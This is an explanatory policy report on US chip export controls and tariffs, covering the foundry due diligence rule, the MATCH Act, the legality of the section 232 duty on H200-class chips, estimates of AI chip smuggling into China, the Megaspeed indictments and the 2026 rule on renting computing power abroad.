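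### When a foreign foundry makes the chip

A Chinese company without good machines can hire a foundry that has them. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese design company, Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei. A foundry knows what a die looks like, but it relies on the customer to say what chip the die will go into and who will use it.

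BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, which reverses the burden of proof. When a foundry makes a processor die in the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or later, it must presume that the die is for a restricted AI chip under 3A090. It can overcome the presumption in one of these ways:

- The designer is on BIS's approved list or qualifies as "authorized", which is open to many companies from Taiwan and friendly countries but not to Chinese ones. The foundry can then accept the designer's account of the chip's performance.
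- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list confirms the same thing.

A foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count from its die area and manufacturing process, without relying on the customer's word. The count also separates AI chips from ordinary ones fairly well. Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion transistors, while a leading phone chip of 2023 had about 19 billion. Because ordinary chips keep gaining transistors, the rule raises the limit for chips without HBM to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

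A Chinese phone company can still use TSMC as long as a trusted firm packages the chip. The rule leaves the checking to companies that see the chip itself and would lose a lot by breaking American law. SMIC cannot be trusted and is not afraid of losing American goodwill, so the rule does little about the chips it makes for Huawei.

### CoCom and the Toshiba case

American officials had trouble with allied machine exports long before ASML. CoCom, the Cold War export control committee, had no treaty or inspectors and relied on each member government to license its own companies' exports. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard milling machines that could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, which helps in carving large, smooth propeller blades. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the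 computers that guided the machines.

CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, so the companies told their governments that the equipment was a simpler type. An employee of a Japanese trading firm involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, which denied everything, and they did not pursue the matter until the Americans returned with better evidence. When the affair became public in 1987, the shipyard had been using the machines for several years.

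The damage is hard to measure. Smoother propellers make a submarine quieter and harder to find, but Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. A spy ring in the US Navy had also told Moscow how easily the Americans could hear its submarines.

Governments tightened export controls quickly once Congress threatened the companies' American business. Members smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and a 1988 law barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from selling in the United States for three years. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan raised the maximum prison term for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more inspectors, and Norway also tightened its law. CoCom's members agreed to shorten their lists of controlled goods and enforce them better.

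The Toshiba Machine case is a good argument for watching allied exporters, but it only partly resembles the dispute over ASML. Toshiba Machine lied to its own government about a sale that Japan had already agreed to forbid, whereas ASML has been selling DUV machines that Dutch law allows. Better inspections fixed the Toshiba problem, but stopping ASML's sales requires the Dutch government to change its rules on what China may buy.

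### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would force the decision. House members introduced a companion bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the final text of the annual defense bill, which includes a version of the act, on December 8. As of December 9, neither chamber had voted on that text.

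The original Senate bill, published by the U.S. Congress, would have required American officials to begin talks immediately with allied countries that supply chipmaking equipment and seek countrywide controls or "other policies that have the same practical effect". According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), the April version would have banned sales and servicing for advanced factories in China. It named five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei, and would have restricted two of them, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, for the first time.

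The December text, as described in Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), would require the Commerce Department to issue rules within 150 days of the bill becoming law. If an ally did not match the American controls, the department would extend them to that country's equipment. The text names ASML's immersion DUV machines and advanced tools for hybrid bonding and thermocompression bonding. Memory makers use thermocompression bonders to stack the dies in HBM, and hybrid bonding, which joins copper contacts directly, may replace them in later generations. The act would therefore make it harder for CXMT to learn to make HBM, which BIS stopped China from buying in 2024. It would also put pressure on more governments, since Hanmi, a leading maker of HBM bonders, is South Korean.

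The new countrywide controls would exempt existing factories whose owners have their headquarters and ultimate parent outside the countries of concern. This mainly helps Samsung and SK hynix, although 권 (2026) notes in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* that they still need yearly American permits to bring equipment into their Chinese plants. McGuire, who favors a complete ban on AI chips for China, told Reuters that the final equipment provisions were weaker than the originals. Neither Korean report's summary of the text mentions servicing. If negotiators dropped the servicing ban, they gave up the only measure that would affect the hundreds of immersion machines already in China.

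The US already has the legal means to override an ally's export decisions. Foreign machines often contain American software, measuring systems or control algorithms, and Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* explains that the US could block sales of such machines between two foreign companies by expanding the foreign direct product rule. ASML would find this especially hard to escape because it makes light sources in San Diego. BIS chose to exempt Japan and the Netherlands in December 2024, and it can keep exempting them indefinitely. The act would limit that discretion by requiring countries to adopt matching controls to qualify for an exemption.

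The Dutch government calls this unacceptable. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given the existing agreements, and Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma left for Washington on December 9 to lobby against it, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

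Their objection is partly about sovereignty and partly practical. The allies have so far cooperated because Washington persuaded them, with some pressure. A company that obeys only under threat has a reason to remove American parts from its products. Removing them would take ASML many years, so the threat would probably work at first. The history of the NXT:1980i suggests that the Dutch would rather write a similar rule themselves than leave the decision to American officials.

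The deadline could also let Chinese companies stockpile equipment before the controls begin. BIS usually puts its export rules into effect at once, whereas the act would give these companies up to 150 days' notice, on top of the months Congress has already spent debating it. ASML sold 279 DUV machines worldwide in 2025 and can't suddenly build many more, which limits how many China could buy in that time, but spare parts are easier to stockpile.

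## What do the chip tariffs do, and are they lawful?

The United States controls exports of chips and chipmaking machines to limit what China can build. President Trump has given a different reason for taxing imported chips: the United States makes too few of its own. But the tariff he imposed in January 2026 falls almost entirely on chips that pass through the country on their way to China. It therefore looks a lot like a charge for permission to export, which would be legally doubtful under both the Constitution and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

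### What section 232 allows

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department investigates first and has 270 days to report. If it finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and what to do. Unlike most other trade laws, Section 232 does not require the government to show that a foreign country broke a trade commitment or that an American industry suffered, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The law also tells officials to treat economic welfare as part of national security, so almost any important industry can qualify. Trump has used it for steel, cars, copper and lumber.

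Courts have mostly let presidents use the law as they like. The law allows presidents to "adjust the imports" of a product but doesn't specify how. In 1975, President Ford used it to raise fees on imported oil, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled the next year that adjusting imports can include charging fees on them.

Commerce began its chip investigation on April 1, 2025 and reported on December 22. It found that missiles, radar, power grids and hospitals depend on chips, and that the United States fully makes only about 10% of the chips it needs. That figure is hard to check because Commerce had not released the report when Trump acted on it. It also depends heavily on the definition of "fully", which presumably excludes chips made in an American factory but packaged in an Asian one.

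### A duty written for two chips

The commerce secretary recommended a narrow duty first, while American officials negotiated with chipmaking countries, and then broad tariffs at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American production. Trump ordered the narrow duty on January 14, 2026, and it took effect the next day.

The 25% applies to computer hardware containing a processor that falls within one of two ranges, which the proclamation's annex in the Federal Register sets out:

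| Total processing performance (TPP) | Memory bandwidth (GB a second) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Over 14,000 and under 17,500 | Over 4,500 and under 5,000 | Nvidia H200 (15,832 and 4,800) |
| Over 20,800 and under 21,100 | Over 5,800 and under 6,200 | AMD MI325X (20,920 and 6,000) |

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* gives the same two chips as its examples. Better chips are outside the ranges, so no importer owes anything under the proclamation on Nvidia's B200. The older H100 is also outside them, because its memory is too slow. The ranges make much more sense as a way to collect money on the chips Trump had agreed to let China buy than as a way to move advanced chipmaking to America. A government with the latter aim would be unlikely to leave out the most advanced chips.

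Even an H200 or MI325X is exempt if the importer will use it in the United States for one of these purposes:

- a data center, defined as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI
- repairs, replacements, or research and development
- a startup, which here means an "emerging growth company", a category in securities law for companies with revenue below about $1.2 billion a year
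- consumer electronics or civil industrial equipment outside data centers
- the public sector
- anything else that the commerce secretary decides will strengthen the American supply chain

These exemptions cover most domestic buyers, but a large insurance company that put H200s in a 20-megawatt data center in Ohio might have to pay the tariff unless it could classify the work as research.

### What one H200 pays

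Suppose an H200 has a declared value of $30,000 when it reaches the United States. The steps are the same at any price.

1. The finished H200 goes from Taiwan to an American port, since BIS is unlikely to license a direct shipment to China.
2. The importer declares the chip to customs. A data center in China is not an exempt use, so the importer pays 25% of $30,000, or $7,500.
3. An independent laboratory tests a sample from the shipment.
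4. Nvidia exports the chip to its Chinese customer under a BIS license.

An importer that re-exports goods can usually reclaim 99% of the duty, a refund called drawback. The proclamation does not allow drawback, so the Treasury keeps the whole $7,500. Nvidia would have to charge the customer $37,500 to have $30,000 left after the duty.

The duty depends on the chip's value at import, which may be lower than its price in China. If an Nvidia subsidiary imported a chip for $20,000 and resold it for $30,000, the duty would be $5,000, or about 17% of the sale price. The Treasury may therefore collect less than the 25% of sales that Trump announced in December 2025, although customs can reject an unrealistic price between related companies.

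### The 15% share of H20 sales

Four months before that announcement, the administration had tried to collect money from chip exports more directly. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calculated that Nvidia would have owed $1.1 billion on the $7.1 billion of H20s it had expected to sell in one quarter. The White House said it was still working out whether the deal was legal, Tom's Hardware reported. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

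One obstacle is the Constitution, which says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The clause was included because Southern delegates in 1787 feared that Congress would tax their crops. The Supreme Court still enforces it strictly. In 1998 the Court unanimously barred the government from charging exporters 0.125% of the value of cargo passing through American ports. The government called the charge a user fee, but the Court rejected that description because the value of a cargo is a poor measure of the port services a ship uses.

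The government may charge user fees, such as a docking charge at a government port. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that he did not see how the chip payments could count as one. He is surely right, since reviewing an application for $1 billion of chips does not cost the government $150 million.

But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the payments, points out that the constitutional argument does not cover chips shipped to China from another country, because they are not "exported from any State". TSMC made the H20s in Taiwan, so most of them did not need to pass through the United States.

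ECRA prohibits any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application, regardless of where the shipment starts. Thea Kendler, who ran export licensing at BIS under President Biden, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority for the deal was "murky" even if the payments were separate from the licensing process. The claim that they were separate would be hard to defend in court, because Trump told reporters that he had asked Huang for 20% in return for allowing the exports and had settled for 15%.

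### Does an import duty solve the problem?

The H200 duty has a much better legal basis than the H20 payments. Congress may tax imports and has let the president do so under section 232. An import duty does not become an export tax just because the owner later exports the goods. Customs collects the duty when the chip arrives, whether or not BIS grants a license, so it is harder to call it a license fee.

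The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* treats the duty and the January license rule as one "Chips Arrangement" because the rule brings the chips into the United States and the duty taxes them when they arrive. The White House said the chips had to come for a "security review", but the laboratory checks only their technical specifications, which it could do just as well in Taiwan.

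Routing the chips through the United States made the charge easier to collect, but it also weakens one of the government's defenses. The Constitution clearly bars taxes on exports from any State. That covers an H200 that stops in California on its way to China, but it did not cover an H20 sent straight from Taiwan to Shanghai.

Judges could still decide that this is an ordinary import duty. The government would point out that it also applies to chips re-exported to other countries and to a few that stay in the United States, like those in the Ohio example. A challenger would reply that the exemptions cover nearly every importer except those selling to China. In 1901 the Supreme Court looked past the form of a tax when it struck down a stamp tax on export shipping documents, because taxing the documents amounted to taxing the goods.

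The duty also has little to do with the finding used to justify it. Commerce found that the United States relies too heavily on foreign chips, but an H200 bound for China does not add to that reliance, and it enters the country only because BIS requires it to. This is a good criticism of the policy, but the export tax argument is a more serious threat to the duty. Judges rarely question a president's judgment under section 232, so this criticism is probably a weak argument in court.

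A court may never hear a challenge to the payments, because Nvidia and AMD wanted the licenses and have little reason to sue the government that grants them. Lawfare, a website on national security law, argues that others could sue, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that lose Chinese customers and Americans whose chip orders are delayed. The government would answer that the exports harm these challengers, not the payments. Lawfare replies that Trump would not have allowed the exports without the payments. That is plausible, but a judge would have to accept a claim about what the president would otherwise have done.

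### The Supreme Court ruling and section 301

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Trump had used for his "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world, does not authorize tariffs. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Court reasoned that IEEPA lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, but that the power to tax belongs to Congress and permission to regulate does not necessarily include it. EMSNow's *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that Congress would have granted a tariff power explicitly, "as it consistently has in other tariff statutes".

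The chip duty survived the ruling because it was imposed under section 232. The ruling made that law more valuable to the administration. It did the same for section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) impose duties in response to unfair foreign practices.

The older section 301 duties on chips target China. President Biden's administration doubled the rate on Chinese-made semiconductors to 50% in January 2025. President Trump's administration added another duty that December but set it at zero until June 2027. Neither duty applies to the AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

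Trump has since used section 301 against friendly countries too. A 10% tariff on Taiwan took effect on July 24, 2026, and analysts at the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research expected it to have little effect on advanced chipmaking, according to TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026). On November 25, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had harmed American commerce through excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed maximum rates of 20% for China and 15% for Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). None of the proposed rates is in force, and requests to speak at the hearings are due by January 5, 2027.

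Chips are exempt from this proposal because section 232 already covers them, as 안 (2026) reported in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*. USTR still used South Korea's memory industry as evidence against the country, noting that its companies have more than 70% of the world DRAM market. A large market share does not prove excess capacity, and the high-bandwidth memory these companies make is in short supply.

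### What the duty has reached

Companies have paid the January duty on very few imports. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that companies brought $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the United States in the first half of 2026 "without meaningfully paying it". At 25%, the duty on all of them would have been almost $36 billion.

The performance ranges probably spared more of these imports than the exemption for data centers, which Hsiao credits. American buyers have largely moved on to Blackwell chips, which are too powerful for the duty to cover. If Trump ended the exemption but kept the ranges, most new AI data centers would still pay no duty.

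The duty has not raised much money from its main target either. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to late October would bring in about $600 million if the declared import value matched the sale price, and those shipments have since stopped.

### The broader tariffs still to come

Trump has been able to take further measures since July. Section 232 allows this if negotiations have not produced an agreement within 180 days, and that period ended on July 13. The commerce secretary also had to send him a report on data center chips by July 1 so that he could decide whether to change the duty. Stan (2026) reported in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the department had not published it by late August, leaving companies to plan data centers without knowing what their equipment would cost.

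Officials were then considering duties on foreign chips inside consumer electronics and servers, according to *US considers sweeping new tariffs on foreign semiconductors* (Ramesh, 2026). On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "targeted" policy under which companies that produce in the United States would not pay (The Korea Times' *Lutnick*, 2026). Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes the exemption as covering companies that commit to producing there, which could let a company qualify years before its factory is built.

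The trade agreement with Taiwan that Commerce announced on January 15, 2026 shows how officials might handle this. According to The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026), a Taiwanese company could import up to 2.5 times its planned American capacity duty-free while it builds a factory, and 1.5 times its actual capacity once the factory is finished. Suppose TSMC builds a factory for 100,000 wafers a year. It could import the equivalent of 250,000 wafers duty-free during construction and 150,000 afterward. The finished factory would make another 100,000, so TSMC's tariff-free supply would stay at 250,000. The formula encourages companies to build without cutting off their customers during construction, as long as officials can tell whether a factory is really being built.

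As of early December 2026, the broader tariffs were still only a threat. On December 4, Trump warned that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*).

### Do tariffs bring chipmaking home?

Trump made that threat after attending a groundbreaking ceremony in Arizona, where TSMC had just added $100 billion to its planned investment, for a potential total of $365 billion (Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*). The planned total was about $65 billion in 2024, before Trump returned to office. This increase is the best evidence that his approach works, and the threat of tariffs probably contributed to it. But TSMC first announced the site in 2020, Congress approved large subsidies for American chip factories in 2022, and demand for AI chips has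 grown rapidly since. No one can say how much of the increase is due to tariffs, and some of the $365 billion may never be spent.

The one advantage of threatening a chip tariff rather than imposing it is that data centers don't have to pay it. But the threat becomes less convincing each time a deadline passes without a tariff, and it makes planning harder for the companies whose investment the US government wants.

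Tariffs that take effect have a worse record. Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce, economists at the Federal Reserve, studied the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 and found that they reduced manufacturing employment on balance. Protected factories gained a little, but others lost more because their materials cost more and foreign governments retaliated. Chip factories are unusually exposed to higher costs because they need a lot of steel and copper, which Trump already taxes, and their most important machines are imported. Commerce's investigation also covered chipmaking equipment, so the broader tariffs could include it. A 25% duty would add $45 million to the price of a $180 million EUV machine. No American company makes these machines, so the duty would make factories in Arizona more expensive without protecting any American producer.

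### Tariffs and export controls can work against each other

A tariff on chips for American data centers would reduce the lead in computing power that the export controls are meant to protect. If imported servers make up 60% of a data center's cost, a 25% duty on them raises the total by 15%, and the same budget buys 13% less computing power. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, estimated in June that applying the duty to data centers would cost the economy about $90 billion a year and reduce employment by 243,000 jobs, according to Stan. The association has an interest in a high number, but $90 billion is not absurd, since a 25% duty on every processing unit imported at the pace of early 2026 would come to about $72 billion a year.

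Taxing the chips that go to China is also an odd way to protect national security. A $7,500 duty does not reduce any danger from Tencent having an H200. Sacks argues that the United States gains by keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia chips, but the duty makes those chips more expensive and helps Huawei compete. The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, warned in 2025 that a charge on chip exports would encourage smuggling and give China another reason to make its own chips. The duty also gives the government a bad incentive to approve exports, because it collects nothing when it blocks them.

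Export controls can also obstruct the tariffs' goal. Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK hynix, planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash memory plants in upstate New York. It hoped to pay for them partly by expanding production in Dalian, China, but the expansion required American equipment. Lee reports that the US government had not licensed the equipment, and that Solidigm dropped the New York plants.

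## How do restricted users still get chips or computing power?

A Chinese company that can't get a license for Nvidia's newest chips can buy smuggled ones, which breaks American law. It can also rent computing power from a data center in another country, which was generally legal until November 19, 2026. Russia's arms factories mostly need simpler chips, like those in cars and appliances, and buy them through resellers in countries that have not joined the sanctions.

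### How many AI chips have smugglers moved?

Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that AI chips are easy to divert for two reasons. Factories outside the United States make most of them, so American police rarely get a chance to stop a shipment. A chip also often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is another chance to divert it.

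The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), combines two methods. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One way to estimate smuggling is to count the chips that leave legal trade. Epoch AI added up the chips in cases from indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025 and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

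The estimate of smuggled chips depends mainly on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. As a rough calculation, if half of the alleged chips reached China, that is 141,000 chips. Epoch AI's middle guess, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and reporters detect 25% of smuggling, so the true total would be 141,000 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000. With a detection rate of 80% it would be 176,000, and with 10% it would be 1.41 million. Epoch AI's full simulation gives similar results, with a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

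The other method estimates how many chips are sold inside China. Reporters have found dozens of sellers, so Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then added an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was 700,000 chips.

Other researchers have reached similar numbers. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from the CNAS study and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024.

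Trade records are a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Importers have little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, since China does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States restricts. The $3.2 billion gap would be roughly 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the average in the largest smuggling case. Two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

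Public documents show only a tiny part of this trade, but they identify some of the users. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. Kondi also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

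Smugglers have very probably moved more than 100,000 advanced chips into China. A figure several times higher is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia technology in servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty in October. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang is a fugitive, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). Super Micro says the men violated its policies and that it is cooperating.

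Prosecutors specifically describe $510 million worth of servers reaching China in April and May 2025, and they allege that most of the other servers went there too. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) checks that claim against Thailand's data center capacity. A company in Bangkok reportedly received the servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand had only a few hundred.

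The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a further charge on December 8. Prosecutors accuse Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company, of working with Liaw and Chang to divert servers for Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, and for its customers. They allege that the men used dummy servers to fool inspectors. Shao is believed to be in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that, according to the department, one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. If so, this is one of the clearest public links between the smuggling and China's arms industry, although it does not show that the company used the chips to design weapons.

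Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. That is more than three times the number of licensed H200s that Grunewald thinks have entered mainland China. Keeping the chips in Southeast Asia and renting them to Chinese companies would generally have been legal, but shipping them to China would have required a license.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and when it audited Megaspeed's chips late that year, it found about 86,000 but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of them, but did not publish a count. Prosecutors now allege that Megaspeed helped divert chips, but they have not charged the company, which denies wrongdoing. The discrepancy remains unresolved, and Epoch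 AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 chips went to China.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In May 2025, he had said there was no evidence of diversion. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes the testimony as the first time he acknowledged smuggling to China. House members had questioned him privately for more than 11 hours two days before the hearing (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

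Jensen Huang's admission that chips are smuggled is good evidence that it happens, because the admission hurts his own company, but his defense of Nvidia is much harder to check. In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China." That doesn't establish how hard Nvidia looked for signs of diversion. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), he said Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect servers that were still in boxes.

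Senators also asked about Huang's affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He said he gave her no confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. The indictment does not accuse her of anything, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said on December 6 that the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang broke the law.

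### Renting chips in another country

To train a model on rented chips, a Chinese company sends its data and code to a data center in, say, Malaysia and downloads the finished weights. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

This was legal because BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export law covered the machine, which stayed in Malaysia. The distinction made less sense once a foreign customer could rent enough servers to train a leading model instead of only a few.

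The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 leaves most of that reasoning in place. It still controls the chips and not the renting itself. A company needs a license to export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out at:

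12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758, or about 760 H200s

For the newer B200, at 36,000 TPP each, the threshold is only 333 chips. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, which would take roughly five months on 760 H200s. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to train a model like V3 slowly, but not enough to compete with the largest laboratories.

The limit applies to each data center, or to a group of "linked" ones that share work as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to work out whether BIS would count them together. A Chinese company might rent 700 chips at each of 10 unconnected sites and stay below the limit at each. This would work well for running a finished model for users, but poorly for training a large one, because training requires fast links between the chips.

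The rule also applies if an operator changes customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already provided more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable. BIS cannot easily take back chips in Malaysia, so its main threat is to refuse the operator new ones.

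A separate rule requires a license to equip data centers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever they serve. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. Qualifying American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt, though the exporter must report the transactions. Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. The exemption is a reasonable way to reduce risk, since BIS can punish an American parent company much more easily than a foreign one, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

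The technology industry had objected to similar proposals before the rule appeared. O'Bagy, who works on AI policy for the technology lobbying group TechNet, argued that cloud providers would struggle to confirm who and where their users are, especially when users try to deceive them. She was referring to bills such as the Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House and would extend export controls directly to remote access.

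The threshold addresses part of her objection. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, 760 H200s cost almost $17 million a year to rent, so a provider has good reason to know who is paying. But it may not know who owns the customer. Kondi describes Megaspeed as having a web of owners who may have ties to China. A Chinese company can rent through a middleman like that, and the provider can truthfully say that its customer is from Singapore.

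### Russia and ordinary chips

Russia's missiles need far less computing power than an AI model does. *Silicon Lifeline*, an August 2022 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research group, found at least 450 different foreign-made components in 27 Russian military systems, including cruise missiles. Most came from American companies. American export controls covered only about 80 of the components, and the others were mostly ordinary parts that anyone could buy from a distributor.

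The United States and more than 30 other countries restricted chip exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but the trade soon moved to other routes. Bloomberg reported that Kazakhstan's sales of advanced chips to Russia rose from $12,000 in 2021 to $3.7 million in 2022, and China and Hong Kong became much larger suppliers. The KSE Institute in Kyiv and an international group of sanctions experts calculated that Russia imported $8.77 billion of "battlefield goods", including chips, in the first 10 months of 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions.

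Economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other customers. These goods include many products besides chips. If Russia is paying more per item, the quantity it imports has probably fallen by more than the 10% fall in import value.

Higher chip prices do little to stop missile production, though. If a $1 million missile contains $5,000 of Western chips, an 87% premium adds $4,350, or less than half a percent of the missile's price. AI companies are much more sensitive to price. Epoch AI says smuggled chips may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and even the lower markup would add about $1.5 billion to the cost of 100,000 chips. Smuggling that many chips also means moving truckloads of servers, while the chips for a missile fit in a small parcel.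 Controls on AI chips therefore have a better chance of working than controls on the chips in Russian weapons, though neither can stop every shipment.

Pressure on banks helped where customs checks could not. In December 2023, President Biden threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry, and Turkish and Chinese banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments. One bank handles payments for many traders, so officials can threaten it without finding each trader.

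### Checking where a chip is

Members of Congress want to make chips easier for investigators to find. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would give exporters 180 days after the bill became law to equip advanced AI chips with a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned a chip had gone somewhere it should not be. The House's final version of the annual defense bill includes the act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). As of December 9, 2026, the House had not voted on it.

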